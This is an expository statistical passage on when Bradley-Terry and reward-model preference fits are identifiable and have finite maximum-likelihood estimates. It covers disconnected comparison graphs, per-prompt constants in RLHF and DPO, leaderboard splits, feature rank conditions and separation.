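Suppose annotators compare A only with B, and C only with D. They prefer A to B in 3 of 4 comparisons and C to D in 2 of 3. With the items in alphabetical order,

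$$X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4&0&0\\-4&4&0&0\\0&0&3&-3\\0&0&-3&3\end{pmatrix},$$

and the null space consists of all combinations of (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

Each item here has a single opponent. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that in this situation the fitted gap reproduces the observed win rate exactly, provided each side won at least once. Hence $r_A-r_B=\ln 3\approx1.10$ and $r_C-r_D=\ln 2\approx0.69$. The maximisers are

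$$r=(s+1.10,\; s,\; t+0.69,\; t)$$

for any numbers $s$ and $t$. The gap between A and C is $s-t+0.41$, which can take any value.

To remove the harmless constant, set D's score to zero. One constant remains, and we can use it to slide A and B past C and D:

| Score of B | Ranking, best first | Probability of preferring A to C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | A, B, C, D | 80% |
| 0.30 | A, C, B, D | 67% |
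| −0.20 | A, C, D, B | 55% |
| −0.80 | C, A, D, B | 40% |
| −2.00 | C, D, A, B | 17% |

All five rows have exactly the same likelihood. Another million comparisons of A with B would make the estimate of 1.10 very precise, but would not rule out any of the rows.

The data do rule something out, though. Six rankings put A above B and C above D, and only five appear in the table. The missing one is C, A, B, D, which would require the gap between A and B to fit inside the gap between C and D, and 1.10 is larger than 0.69. In terms of the test above, the contrast $(r_A-r_B)-(r_C-r_D)$ has coefficients (1, −1, −1, 1), which sum to zero in both components, so every maximiser gives it the value 0.41. We can therefore learn that annotators preferred A to B more strongly than C to D, without learning whether A is better than C. (This assumes that annotators were equally noisy on both questions. If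 the first pair had been easier to judge, the same win rates could have come from equal gaps.)

### When a split graph has a finite estimate

The four-item example has infinitely many maximisers, all of them finite. Noothigattu and colleagues prove in a lemma that a finite maximiser exists if and only if every connected component of the comparison graph is strongly connected. The graph as a whole doesn't have to be strongly connected. The example meets this condition because A and B each beat the other at least once, as did C and D.

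The proof starts by setting one score in each component to zero, since adding the same constant to every score in a component doesn't change the likelihood. Suppose some score in a strongly connected component is enormous. Then somewhere between that score and zero there is a wide gap with items on both sides. Because the component is strongly connected, an item below the gap beat an item above it at least once, which has a tiny probability under the model. If the gap is wide enough, the whole dataset is less likely than it would be with all scores equal. The search for a maximum can therefore be limited to a closed, bounded region, where a continuous function always has one.

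Conversely, if a component isn't strongly connected, it contains a set of items that beat the component's other items at least once and never lost to them. Raising the scores of that set always increases the likelihood, so there is no maximum.

A companion lemma shows that if a maximiser exists, it is unique up to the overall shift exactly when the comparison graph is connected. Both lemmas extend beyond the Bradley-Terry model. The existence lemma requires only that the choice probability rise strictly and continuously with the score difference, and the uniqueness lemma also requires the logarithm of that probability to be strictly concave. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, satisfies both conditions.

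Bong and Rinaldo rightly say that when the comparisons are disconnected, no amount of data can settle the ranking between items in different groups. But they then conclude that the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist. In the four-item example, it exists but is not unique. Ford's condition for a finite and unique estimate fails both when no estimate exists and when there are many, which may be why people confuse the two.

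If no finite maximum exists, some scores keep growing as the optimiser runs, and a user may notice. With a split graph, the optimiser can settle on scores of ordinary size, and the software can print a complete ranking of all four items. The user can't tell from the output that the order between groups came from the starting point or from a penalty. Searching the list of comparisons for connected components before fitting is much safer, and takes time roughly proportional to the length of the list.

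### Each prompt is at least one group

In language-model data, annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has at least one component of its own. If the reward is unrestricted, so that each combination of prompt and response can have any score, each prompt adds at least one free constant.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states the consequence as a proposition. For any function $c(x)$ of the prompt $x$, the rewards

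$$r(x,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(x,y)+c(x)$$

give the same Bradley-Terry probability for every choice between responses to a single prompt. The zero point of the reward is therefore arbitrary for each prompt separately. A score of 4 for a poem and 2 for an answer to a tax question doesn't mean that the poem is the better response, since adding 3 to every score under the tax prompt would reverse the order and fit the data equally well.

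*ResponseRank* tests its method on MultiPref, a preference dataset with 5,323 distinct prompts. An unrestricted reward fitted to same-prompt comparisons from this dataset would have at least 5,323 free constants. The dataset's four annotations of each comparison help estimate the gap between the two responses but do not affect the constants.

Each prompt has at least one undetermined constant, and it can have more. Suppose a prompt has four responses, and annotators compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The responses then form two components, and the ambiguity shown in the table of five rankings arises among answers to a single question. Zhao's proposition describes the whole ambiguity only if chains of comparisons link all the responses to each prompt.

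Some common uses of reward scores depend on these constants. For example, a developer might keep every response that scores above 2 for further training. With an unrestricted reward, that rule could keep all the responses to one prompt and discard all the responses to another because of constants that no annotator influenced. Picking the best response to each prompt is safer because it only uses differences within a prompt. Whether the constants affect a policy trained on the reward depends on whether training also uses only those differences. Zhao recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, instead of treating its raw score as an absolute measure of quality. But testing on held-out pairs can't detect a wrong constant if both responses in each pair answer the same prompt.

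Direct preference optimization makes use of this freedom. As Zhao explains, if a policy $\pi$ maximises a reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Here $\rho(x,y)$ is the response's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under the reference policy, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is too large to compute for a language model. DPO can be trained without this sum because $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. If annotators compared responses to two different prompts, $x$ and $x'$, the log-odds would contain $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log Z(x')$, and the standard DPO loss would no longer follow from the model.

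### Poems, code and the strength of a preference

Groups can also be much larger than a prompt. *ResponseRank* considers a dataset in which annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, and concludes that comparing utility across the two domains "is not grounded". For free scores, this is the Laplacian result with $K=2$, provided that comparisons link all the poems to one another and all the code samples to one another. A reward model with shared features may still give a definite answer across domains, because the same weights score both, but that answer relies on each feature being worth the same in both domains.

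The method in *ResponseRank* also uses the apparent strength of each preference, ranking comparisons by signals such as response time or annotator agreement. The paper acknowledges that the method inherits the limits of the Bradley-Terry model, but suggests that the extra signal may help constrain the learned utilities when data are limited.

With free scores, the extra signal can't determine the constants. The method represents the strength of a preference for A over B as $r_A-r_B$ and learns from the order of such gaps. Adding a constant to every poem's score leaves the gaps between poems unchanged, so their order relative to the gaps between code samples stays the same. In the four-item example, a perfect measurement of strength would show that the first gap exceeds the second by 0.41, which we already know from the choices. We still need a comparison, or a chain of comparisons, that links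 an item in one group to an item in the other.

### Comparing averages across matched groups

Some researchers split the graph on purpose to reduce the number of comparisons. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) fits Bradley-Terry scores to language models' choices between tasks from GDPval, a collection of work tasks in nine economic sectors. It numbers the tasks in each sector from 1 to 20 and compares each task only with the tasks of the same number in the other sectors. The graph therefore has 20 components of nine tasks each, with 720 distinct pairs instead of the 16,110 needed to compare all 180 tasks with one another.

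The paper fits all the scores in a single optimisation with a penalty on their squared size. It acknowledges that this penalty, rather than any direct comparison, determines how scores in different components relate to each other. Therefore, its analyses of the coherence and strength of the models' preferences use only pairs that the models actually compared. This precaution is right, because a claim that a model prefers task 3 in one sector to task 7 in another would rest on the penalty.

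The design still allows sectors to be compared across components, using the difference between two sectors' average scores, each taken over 20 tasks. In every component, this difference gives one task a coefficient of 1/20 and another a coefficient of −1/20. The coefficients sum to zero in each component, so all 20 constants cancel and the difference is determined. Researchers can therefore learn which sector's tasks a model prefers on average, even though they cannot rank all 180 tasks.

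The same reasoning applies to reward models. Suppose a developer wants to compare two chatbots by their average reward. If both answer the same prompts, and comparisons link the two answers to each prompt, the prompt constants cancel. If they answer different prompts, the constants remain, and one chatbot may have a higher average only because its prompts have larger constants.

### Retired models on a public leaderboard

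A leaderboard can also split by accident as models come and go. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to users' votes. They found that 205 of its 243 public models had almost stopped receiving battles, although the organisers officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement affected about 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

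A model that joins after another has retired is never compared with it directly, so only a chain of shared opponents can link their scores. Singh and colleagues warn that heavy retirement could break these chains and disconnect the graph, but they don't show that this has happened to the real leaderboard. Retirement alone can't disconnect the graph if the organisers keep the old battles in the data, because a retired model's edges remain and a new model joins the existing component after one battle with any member. A split requires something more, such as a whole generation of models retiring before the next arrives, or a ranking that drops old battles. Rankings for a single language or topic are more vulnerable to a split because they use only some of the edges.

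Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with seven artificial models whose true ratings ran from 1,000 to 1,450. They generated 2,000 battles in each of two scenarios and fitted scores with the Arena's code. The fitted ranking matched the true one when any model could play any other, but it put models D, E, F and G in the wrong places when the pairings were restricted.

The simulation shows that the pattern of battles can spoil a ranking even when their total number stays the same. The cause is less clear, because the paper calls the restricted graph both sparse and disconnected. More battles between the same pairs will eventually correct the ranking if the graph is connected but sparse, but not if it is disconnected, because the order between groups will still depend on how the software chooses among equally good fits. The paper also attributes to Ford the claim that no maximum-likelihood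 estimate exists in the disconnected case, a mistake Bong and Rinaldo also make.

Another simulation in the paper shows that a ranking can be untrustworthy even when the comparison graph is connected. It runs 2,000 battles among four models, first mostly on one type of task and then mostly on another. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first type and 20% of the time on the second. Retiring D halfway through produces a completely different ranking from letting it continue, even though D's earlier battles still link it to the others. The scores are identifiable, but the scoring model is wrong because no single score can describe a chatbot whose strength depends on the task. Adding comparisons between groups would not fix this, whereas in the four-item example, repeated comparisons of A with C would supply the missing information.

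## Can shared features link groups that were never compared?

Comparing items from different groups puts the groups on the same scale directly, but shared features may also do this indirectly. If the reward is $w\cdot\phi$ with the same weights for every item, comparisons within each group provide information about $w$, which determines the reward of every item in every group. Within-group comparisons can therefore remove the free constants between groups, even when no items were compared across groups.

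Shared features can link groups that were never compared, but whether they do depends on the features as well as the comparison graph. In some cases, the comparisons determine every weight even though the graph is disconnected. A connected graph doesn't guarantee this, however. Suppose three answers have features (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and every pair is compared. Any two answers differ by the same amount in both features, so the comparisons can't determine the weights along the direction (1, −1).

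### A rank condition for features and groups together

Li and Xu prove a condition that covers both cases. Let $F$ be the matrix with one row of features for each of the $N$ items and one column for each of the $d$ weights. Let the comparison graph have $K$ connected components, and let $C$ be the matrix whose $K$ columns are their indicator vectors. The weights are identifiable exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}C & F\end{pmatrix}=d+K,$$

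which means that all the columns are linearly independent.

To prove this, suppose two weight vectors differ by $v$. By the same chain argument as for free scores, they give the same probability for every compared pair exactly when the scores $Fv$ are constant on each component, meaning $Fv=Ca$ for some list $a$ of $K$ numbers. If the columns of $C$ and $F$ together are linearly independent, $v$ and $a$ must both be zero, so the two weight vectors are the same.

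Conversely, suppose the columns are dependent. Then $Fv=Ca$ for some $v$ and $a$ that are not both zero. If $v$ were zero, then $Ca=0$, and $a$ would also be zero because no item belongs to two components. So $v$ is nonzero, and adding it to the weights does not change any probability that could be learned from annotators' answers.

When the condition fails, some nonzero weighting of the features gives all items within each group the same score, as (1, −1) did in the earlier table with prompts A and B.

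The condition also limits how many weights the data can identify. The matrix has $N$ rows, so its rank is at most $N$, and $d$ can't exceed $N-K$. If every prompt has two responses, then $N=2K$, so there must be at least as many prompts as weights.

Li and Xu also allow linear constraints on the weights. In that case, $d$ is the number of weights that remain free, and the columns of $F$ are replaced by their combinations along the directions the constraints permit. A leaderboard whose scores must sum to zero has $N-1$ free weights, so the condition requires a rank of $N-1+K$. That is possible only if $K=1$, which recovers the result that free scores need a connected graph.

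The first part of Li and Xu's corollary shows that the condition holds exactly when the second-moment matrix $M=F^{\top}\mathcal LF$ is positive definite, which is the earlier test. With constraints, $M$ only has to be positive definite on the permitted directions. The condition and the test are equivalent because the Laplacian $\mathcal L$ sends a vector to zero exactly when it is constant on each component. A developer who computes $M$ from the difference vectors therefore doesn't have to find the components first. The version with $C$ is more useful for finding out why the test failed.

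### Two separate pairs can determine both weights

Li and Xu illustrate the disconnected case with four items and two features that take the values 0 and 1. To make it concrete, let the first feature record whether an answer is correct and the second whether it is long. Annotators compare (1, 1) with (0, 0) under one prompt, and (1, 0) with (0, 1) under another. With the items in that order,

$$\begin{pmatrix}C&F\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

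which has rank 4. There are two weights and two components, so the condition holds. The difference vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and if annotators judge both pairs equally often, $M$ is the identity matrix.

Now add some outcomes to the example. Suppose annotators prefer the long, correct answer to the short, wrong one 3 times in 4, and also prefer the short, correct answer to the long, wrong one 3 times in 4. The maximum-likelihood estimate satisfies

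$$w_1+w_2=\ln 3,\qquad w_1-w_2=\ln 3,$$

so $w=(\ln 3,0)$. Correctness and length go together under the first prompt and pull in opposite directions under the second. Since annotators favoured the correct answer equally often in both, the fit gives correctness all the credit and length none.

These weights also predict preferences between answers to different prompts. The two correct answers receive the same reward, so the model predicts a probability of 1/2 that one is preferred to the other, although no annotator compared them. If each answer had a separate score, that probability could take any value strictly between 0 and 1.

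The result depends on the choice of pairs as well as the features. Suppose annotators had instead compared (0, 0) with (0, 1), and (1, 0) with (1, 1). The items, the features and the number of components are the same, but both difference vectors are now (0, 1). Correctness is constant within each pair and differs between them, so its weight cannot be distinguished from a group constant. There are three ways to divide these four answers into two pairs, and only Li and Xu's pairing identifies both weights.

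### The prediction depends on an untested assumption

The even odds between the two correct answers follow from assuming that the reward is linear and that its weights are the same under both prompts. The choices in the example can't test either assumption, because they supply only two win rates, and the model's two weights could fit any two win rates strictly between 0 and 1 perfectly.

To see how much depends on linearity, add a third feature, the product of the first two, which is 1 only for a long, correct answer. This lets the value of length depend on whether the answer is correct. The difference vectors become (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0), and (1, 1, −2) is an unidentified direction. It gives a score of 0 to both answers under the first prompt and 1 to both answers under the second, so it is exactly the constant that shared features seemed to have removed. All three weight vectors below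 fit the observed choices equally well:

| Pair across prompts | Weights (1.10, 0, 0) | Weights (2.10, 1, −2) | Weights (0.10, −1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct over short correct | 50% | 27% | 73% |
| Long correct over long wrong | 75% | 52% | 89% |
| Short wrong over short correct | 25% | 11% | 48% |
| Short wrong over long wrong | 50% | 27% | 73% |

The first column shows the linear model. In the second, annotators prefer longer answers when the answers are wrong and shorter ones when they are correct. The third column reverses these preferences.

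More data within groups can test part of the assumption. Comparisons among $N$ items in $K$ components determine $N-K$ independent reward differences, leaving $N-K-d$ to check a linear model with $d$ identifiable weights. In the example, this number is 0. A third prompt with a short, correct answer and a short, wrong one would raise it to 1. The linear model predicts that annotators prefer the correct answer 75% of the time, so a clearly different rate would be evidence against the model. *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (2024) develops a formal goodness-of-fit assessment for models that leave out item-specific scores.

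Comparisons within groups can't show whether the groups differ in reward by a constant that the features don't capture. Suppose a dataset compares poems with poems and code with code, and a developer fits shared weights on clarity and correctness. The matrix $M$ of feature differences may have full rank. If the developer then adds an indicator for code, its column in $M$ is zero because no comparison crosses the groups, so its weight is unidentified. The original model avoided this only by assuming that the weight was zero, which means that a poem and a program with equal clarity and correctness are equally good. Full rank isn't evidence for that assumption, since a developer can always achieve it by leaving out enough features.

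### Fixed features add nothing to separate scores

One might try to relax the assumption by giving each item its own score $u_i$ in addition to the shared features, so that its total reward is $u_i+w\cdot\phi(i)$. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022) study this model in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* for cases such as university rankings, where measured characteristics explain part of a university's standing and $u_i$ accounts for the rest.

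The earlier example with four items and one shared feature had two unidentified directions, and the rank condition gives the number in general. The combined feature matrix has $N$ one-hot columns for the separate scores and $d$ columns for the shared features. Adding the $K$ indicators gives $N+d+K$ columns. The rank is still $N$, because the one-hot columns already have rank $N$ and the rank can't exceed $N$, so exactly $d+K$ directions are unidentified. Even on a connected graph, one direction remains unidentified for the overall constant and one more for each shared feature.

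The separate scores absorb the shared features, because replacing $u$ by $u+Fw$ and setting $w$ to zero leaves every item's total reward unchanged. Dong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*, conclude that adding fixed features to a model with free scores can't raise its maximum likelihood. Criteria that penalise extra parameters, such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), therefore never favour the larger model. Fan and colleagues report that their model outperforms the original Bradley-Terry model in many aspects, but any advantage can't come from a closer fit to the same comparisons.

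Suppose answers A, B and C have lengths of −1, 0 and 1 relative to their average, and a fit with free scores alone gives them rewards of −1.0, 0.2 and 0.8. All the following decompositions have the same likelihood:

| Weight on length | Separate scores of A, B and C | Total rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0, 0.2, 0.8 | −1.0, 0.2, 0.8 |
| 0.9 | −0.1, 0.2, −0.1 | −1.0, 0.2, 0.8 |
| 2.0 | 1.0, 0.2, −1.2 | −1.0, 0.2, 0.8 |

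Someone who reads the third row might say that annotators value length highly and that C is otherwise the worst answer. The first row supports neither statement. Dong and colleagues show that if we require the separate scores to sum to zero and be orthogonal to the features, as Fan and colleagues do, the estimated weights are

$$\hat w=\left(F^{\top}F-\tfrac1N F^{\top}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}F\right)^{-1}F^{\top}\tilde u,$$

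where $\tilde u$ is the vector of rewards fitted without features. This is an ordinary least-squares regression of those rewards on the features, and it gives 0.9 in the example. That number is a reasonable summary of how reward varies with length among the three answers. The comparisons themselves fit a weight of 0 or 2 just as well.

The choice of row doesn't change predictions for the three answers already in the data, because every prediction uses total rewards. But if a new answer's length is 2 above the average and we set its separate score to zero, its reward is 0, 1.8 or 4 depending on the row. This is a problem because scoring new items is the main reason to use features. Sun and colleagues point out that regression on features can score a prompt-response pair before anyone has compared it. To score new answers this way, we need a further assumption that limits the separate scores,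 for example that most of them are zero.

### Features that change from one comparison to the next

An answer's length is the same in every comparison, but its position on the annotator's screen can change. Separate scores can't absorb the effect of position as easily as the effect of length. Home advantage in sport is the classic example, because a team has the same underlying strength in every match but plays only some of them at home.

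The log-odds of preferring item $i$ to item $j$ in comparison $k$ can be written as $u_i-u_j+z_k\cdot b$, where $z_k$ is the difference between their varying features and $b$ holds the weights on those features. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, requires $z_k$ to change sign when the items are swapped, since whatever favours one item counts against the other. So an annotator's tiredness can enter the model only through a difference between the items, for example by making a long answer less attractive.

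Let $S$ be the difference matrix for the separate scores, with a +1 and a −1 in each row, and let $Z$ have the vectors $z_k$ as its rows. If there are $p$ varying features and the scores sum to zero, Dong and colleagues prove that the model is identifiable exactly when $\begin{pmatrix}S&Z\end{pmatrix}$ has rank $N+p-1$. They break this into three parts:

- The comparison graph is connected, so that the scores are identifiable up to a constant.
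- $Z$ has full column rank, so that the varying features are not redundant among themselves.
- The column spaces of $S$ and $Z$ share only the zero vector, so that no set of fixed scores can imitate an effect of the varying features.

The comparisons must again be connected because each item has its own score. Fixed features violate the third part because their differences are $Z=SF$, so every column of $Z$ lies in the column space of $S$. Yan derives a similar rank condition by subtracting from each column of $Z$ the part that separate scores can reproduce. The remainder must have rank $p$, but for fixed features it is zero.

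Dong and colleagues also give a simple test with three items and one varying feature. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the feature of item $j$ minus that of item $i$ when annotators compare the two. Add up these differences around the triangle:

$$T=\delta_{12}+\delta_{23}+\delta_{31}.$$

Differences between fixed scores always cancel around a loop, since $(u_2-u_1)+(u_3-u_2)+(u_1-u_3)=0$. Separate scores can therefore imitate the feature only if its total effect around the loop, $bT$, is also zero. If $T$ is not zero, they can't imitate it, and $b$ is identifiable. Three fixed answers with lengths 1, 2 and 3 give $T=1+1-2=0$, so the test correctly doesn't show that $b$ is identifiable, because separate scores can imitate the effect of length.

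Screen position can be coded as 1 for the answer that appears first and 0 for the one that appears second. Each difference is then 1 or −1, and three such numbers can't add up to zero. Comparing three answers with one another therefore identifies the advantage of appearing first, whatever order the developer uses for each pair. Suppose A appears before B, B before C, and C before A, and annotators choose the first answer 3 times in 4 in each case. A model with scores alone has to give the three answers equal scores and predict even odds for every pair, because each answer beats one of the others and loses to the other at the same rate. A model that includes position fits the choices exactly, with equal scores for the answers and $\ln 3$ added to the log-odds for appearing first.

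With $p$ varying features, the test requires $p$ triangles whose loop sums form a matrix of full rank. Dong and colleagues work through an example with four objects and two features, but they use the wrong differences in both loop sums. The correct sums are (0, 7) and (−5, 8), which are linearly independent, so their conclusion that the model is identifiable is still correct. The test is sufficient but not necessary, since showing the same pair in both orders identifies the position effect without any triangle.

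Whether a feature is fixed also depends on what counts as an item. In a chatbot arena, the items are models, and the same model writes answers of different lengths in different battles. A leaderboard can therefore estimate the value of length separately from the models' scores if the three parts of the condition hold. If each answer had its own score, length would be fixed, and its value could not be separated from the scores.

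Leaving out a varying feature can distort the scores. In Yan's simulation, every pair of subjects met once, and the lower-numbered subject always had the advantage. The plain Bradley-Terry model's largest score error did not shrink as the number of subjects grew, because its scores included the permanent advantage as well as merit. Including the feature gave a smaller error.

Varying features can also improve the fit, which fixed ones can't do once each item has its own score. Dong and colleagues tested this on 6,328 Hong Kong races among 2,814 horses, using each horse's carried weight, starting position and chance of winning implied by the betting odds. The normalised log-likelihood rose from −17.67 to −16.99, and the AIC also improved. Most of the gain came from the betting odds, since adding them alone raised the log-likelihood to −17.05. The odds are already a forecast of the result,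 so the total gain overstates the evidence for the other two features.

### When the features are learned

For a neural reward model, the rank condition applies only to the last layer, with the trained features held fixed. If $M$ has full rank, no other last-layer weights give the same probabilities for the compared pairs, but another network with different features might. In the example with correctness and length, a network that receives those two inputs can compute their product in a hidden layer, so it can produce any of the three columns in the table of predictions.

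If the network is flexible enough to add any function of the prompt to the reward, each prompt again has its own free constant. Two training runs could then each end with a full-rank $M$ but differ on which of two prompts received the better answer.

Sun and colleagues analyse networks that map embeddings to rewards as a form of nonparametric logistic regression, with structural assumptions about the network that play the role linearity played in the four-item example. The more a network can vary its reward from one group to another without affecting the comparisons inside them, the less those comparisons determine across groups. If a network could give every training response an arbitrary score, the comparisons would determine the differences between all the scores only if the comparison graph were connected, as with a leaderboard. Typical reward-model data consist of isolated pairs, so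 any ranking such a network produces across prompts comes from its architecture and training procedure.

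## When does no finite estimate exist, even though the weights are identifiable?

If the difference matrix $X$ has full column rank, the likelihood has at most one maximiser, but it may have none. Suppose a reward model has a feature that records whether an answer contains a slur. In 12 of 10,000 comparisons, exactly one of the two answers contains a slur, and annotators rejected that answer all 12 times. If $X$ has full column rank, the true choice probabilities would determine the weight on slurs. But in this sample, making the weight more negative always raises the probability of those 12 choices and leaves the other 9,988 probabilities unchanged, so no finite weight maximises the likelihood. The 12 choices indicate that the weight is negative but put no limit on how negative it could be.

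### How the likelihood behaves in each direction

As $t$ increases, moving from any weights $w$ to $w+tv$ along a nonzero vector $v$ changes the log-odds of the $k$-th observed choice at the constant rate $x_k\cdot v$. Because $x_k$ points from the rejected item to the preferred one, a negative rate makes the annotator's choice less probable.

If at least one product is negative, the fitted probability of that choice goes to zero as $t$ grows, and the log-likelihood falls without limit. If every product is zero, $v$ is an unidentified direction and the log-likelihood stays constant. If no product is negative and at least one is positive, the log-likelihood rises forever. This last case is separation, and $v$ is a separating direction. The directions that occur in a dataset settle how many maximum-likelihood estimates it has:

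| Directions in the dataset | Finite estimates |
|---|---|
| Every nonzero $v$ has a negative product with some comparison | Exactly one |
| No separating direction, but at least one unidentified direction | Infinitely many |
| At least one separating direction | None |

The last row is immediate, because for any finite $w$ the weights $w+v$ have a higher likelihood. The first row needs more work. A likelihood that falls along every straight line could still, in principle, fail to reach a maximum. Dong and colleagues rule this out in a theorem about models with separate scores and varying features, and the argument carries over to any linear reward. For a single comparison,

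$$-\log\sigma(x_k\cdot w)=\log\left(1+e^{-x_k\cdot w}\right)\ge -x_k\cdot w .$$

Let $\Phi(w)$ be the largest value of $-x_k\cdot w$ over all comparisons. In the first row of the table, $\Phi$ is positive at every nonzero $w$. It is also continuous, so on the sphere of vectors of length 1 it has a smallest value $m>0$. Doubling $w$ doubles $\Phi(w)$, so at any length

$$-L(w)\ge\Phi(w)\ge m\lVert w\rVert .$$

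At $w=0$ every choice has probability 1/2, so $-L(0)=n\ln2$. Any $w$ with norm greater than $n\ln2/m$ therefore fits the data worse than $w=0$. Since $L$ is continuous, it has a maximum on the closed ball of that radius, and this is also its maximum over all weights. The maximizer is unique because no nonzero $v$ satisfies $Xv=0$.

The same argument applies to the middle row within the row space of $X$. A vector in the row space whose products with the comparisons are all zero is perpendicular to itself, so it is zero. Every nonzero vector in the row space therefore has a negative product with some comparison, and there is exactly one maximiser in that space. Adding the unidentified directions to this maximiser gives all the others.

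Albert and Anderson classified these cases for logistic regression in 1984, and Butler and Whelan (2000) applied the classification to paired comparisons in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. Separation is *complete* if some $v$ has a positive product with every comparison, so that all the fitted probabilities can approach 1. It is *quasi-complete* if separating directions exist but each has a zero product with at least one comparison, as in the example with slurs. In that example, the fitted probabilities of the 12 comparisons approach 1, and the remaining 9,988 comparisons determine the other weights, provided that they aren't separated too. *Overlap* is the case in the first row of the table.

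### A finite estimate balances the comparisons

There is another way to see when a finite estimate exists. At a maximum the gradient is zero, so

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-p_k)\,x_k=0 .$$

Each $1-p_k$ is strictly positive at finite weights, so a finite estimate requires positive numbers $a_k$ for which the difference vectors satisfy $\sum_k a_kx_k=0$. This condition is also sufficient. It implies that $\sum_k a_k(x_k\cdot v)=0$ for every $v$. If none of the products $x_k\cdot v$ is negative, they must therefore all be zero, so no $v$ is separating.

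Suppose answers are described by their number of correct claims and their length in hundreds of words, and three comparisons give the difference vectors (2, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, −1). Multiplying these vectors by 1, 2 and 3 and adding them gives zero, so a finite estimate exists. It is about (0.34, 0.61). If $p_k$ is the fitted probability of the observed preference in comparison $k$, the three values of $1-p_k$ are 0.22, 0.43 and 0.65, which are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. Each comparison was made only once, so when comparisons share features, the disagreement that keeps the weights finite can come from different comparisons.

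Reversing the third answer changes its difference to (0, 1). The matrix has the same rank as before, so the weights are still identifiable, but $v=(0,1)$ now has a dot product of 1 with all three differences. The data, which previously gave a unique estimate, are now completely separated and give no finite one.

### Separation and unidentified directions can occur together

Return to comparisons in which one answer has one more correct claim and is also 100 words longer. When annotators preferred that answer in 3 of 4 comparisons, every point on a line was a maximum-likelihood estimate. Suppose instead that they prefer it 4 times out of 4. Then

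$$L(w)=4\log\sigma(w_1+w_2).$$

The log-likelihood is −1.25 when the weights sum to 1, −0.19 when they sum to 3 and −0.0002 when they sum to 10. It approaches zero without reaching it. Any $v$ whose entries have a positive sum is separating, while (1, −1) is unidentified. The dataset has both problems, and each needs its own remedy:

| Comparisons added to the four | Separated? | Unidentified direction? |
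|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| One with difference (1, 1), answered the other way | No | Yes |
| Two with difference (1, −1), answered in opposite ways | Yes | No |
| All three | No | No |

In the second row, the weights sum to $\ln4$, but the data don't determine how that sum is split between correctness and length. In the third row, the data determine that the two weights are equal, but not how large they are. Only the last row gives a single finite answer, about (0.69, 0.69). A ridge penalty would return finite weights despite separation, as would Firth's penalty in a model with full column rank, so finite weights aren't evidence that the data were adequate.

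### Ford's condition for separate scores

When each item has its own score, the product of $v$ with a comparison is $v_{\text{winner}}-v_{\text{loser}}$. Adding a constant to every entry of $v$ doesn't change this difference, so we only need to consider non-constant $v$. Ford's condition requires that in every split of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

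The condition is sufficient. Any non-constant $v$ splits the items into two groups, those with the highest value of $v$ and all the others. By Ford's condition, some item in the second group beat an item in the first. That comparison has a negative product, so $v$ is neither separating nor unidentified. Since this holds for every such $v$, a finite estimate exists and is unique up to the common constant.

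The condition is also necessary. If it fails, some group of items never lost to an item outside it. The direction that raises only that group's scores is separating if the group ever beat an outside item, and unidentified if nobody compared the group with the other items.

Ford's condition holds exactly when the win graph is strongly connected, which is much easier to check than every split, since 100 items have more than $10^{29}$ splits. The win graph has an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, and it is strongly connected if the arrows lead from every item to every other. In that case, for any split, there are paths from each group to the other, and each path contains an arrow that crosses between the groups, so Ford's condition holds. Conversely, suppose the condition holds, and consider the group made up of item $i$ and all the items that the arrows reach from it. If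 any items were outside this group, an item in the group would have beaten one of them, so the arrows would reach that item too, which is a contradiction. The arrows therefore lead from $i$ to every other item.

Ford worked with the exponentials of the scores and required them to sum to 1. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) extends the result to the scores themselves. It holds under any constraint $\alpha\cdot r=0$ that removes the common shift, which requires that the entries of $\alpha$ not sum to zero. The two usual conventions for fixing the level of the scores meet this condition. Neither can produce a finite estimate when none exists, because a separating direction still separates after we shift it to satisfy the constraint.

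### What a separated leaderboard can still predict

Separation doesn't make the data useless. Butler and Whelan read off the fitted probability for every pair of items from the chains of wins between them. If such chains run both ways, the probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they run only from $i$ to $j$, the probability that $i$ wins is 1. If there is no chain in either direction, the probability is arbitrary. (With separation, these are the values that the fitted probabilities can approach as the likelihood approaches its upper limit.)

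Suppose annotators prefer A to B in 3 of 4 comparisons, A to C in 2 of 2, and D to C in 2 of 2. The comparison graph is connected, so the true choice probabilities would determine every score difference. Yet D never lost and C never won, and the fitted probabilities are as follows:

| Pair | Direct comparisons | Chains of wins | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | Both ways | 75% |
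| A over C | 2 | A to C only | 100% |
| B over C | 0 | B to C only | 100% |
| D over C | 2 | D to C only | 100% |
| A over D | 0 | None | Any |
| B over D | 0 | None | Any |

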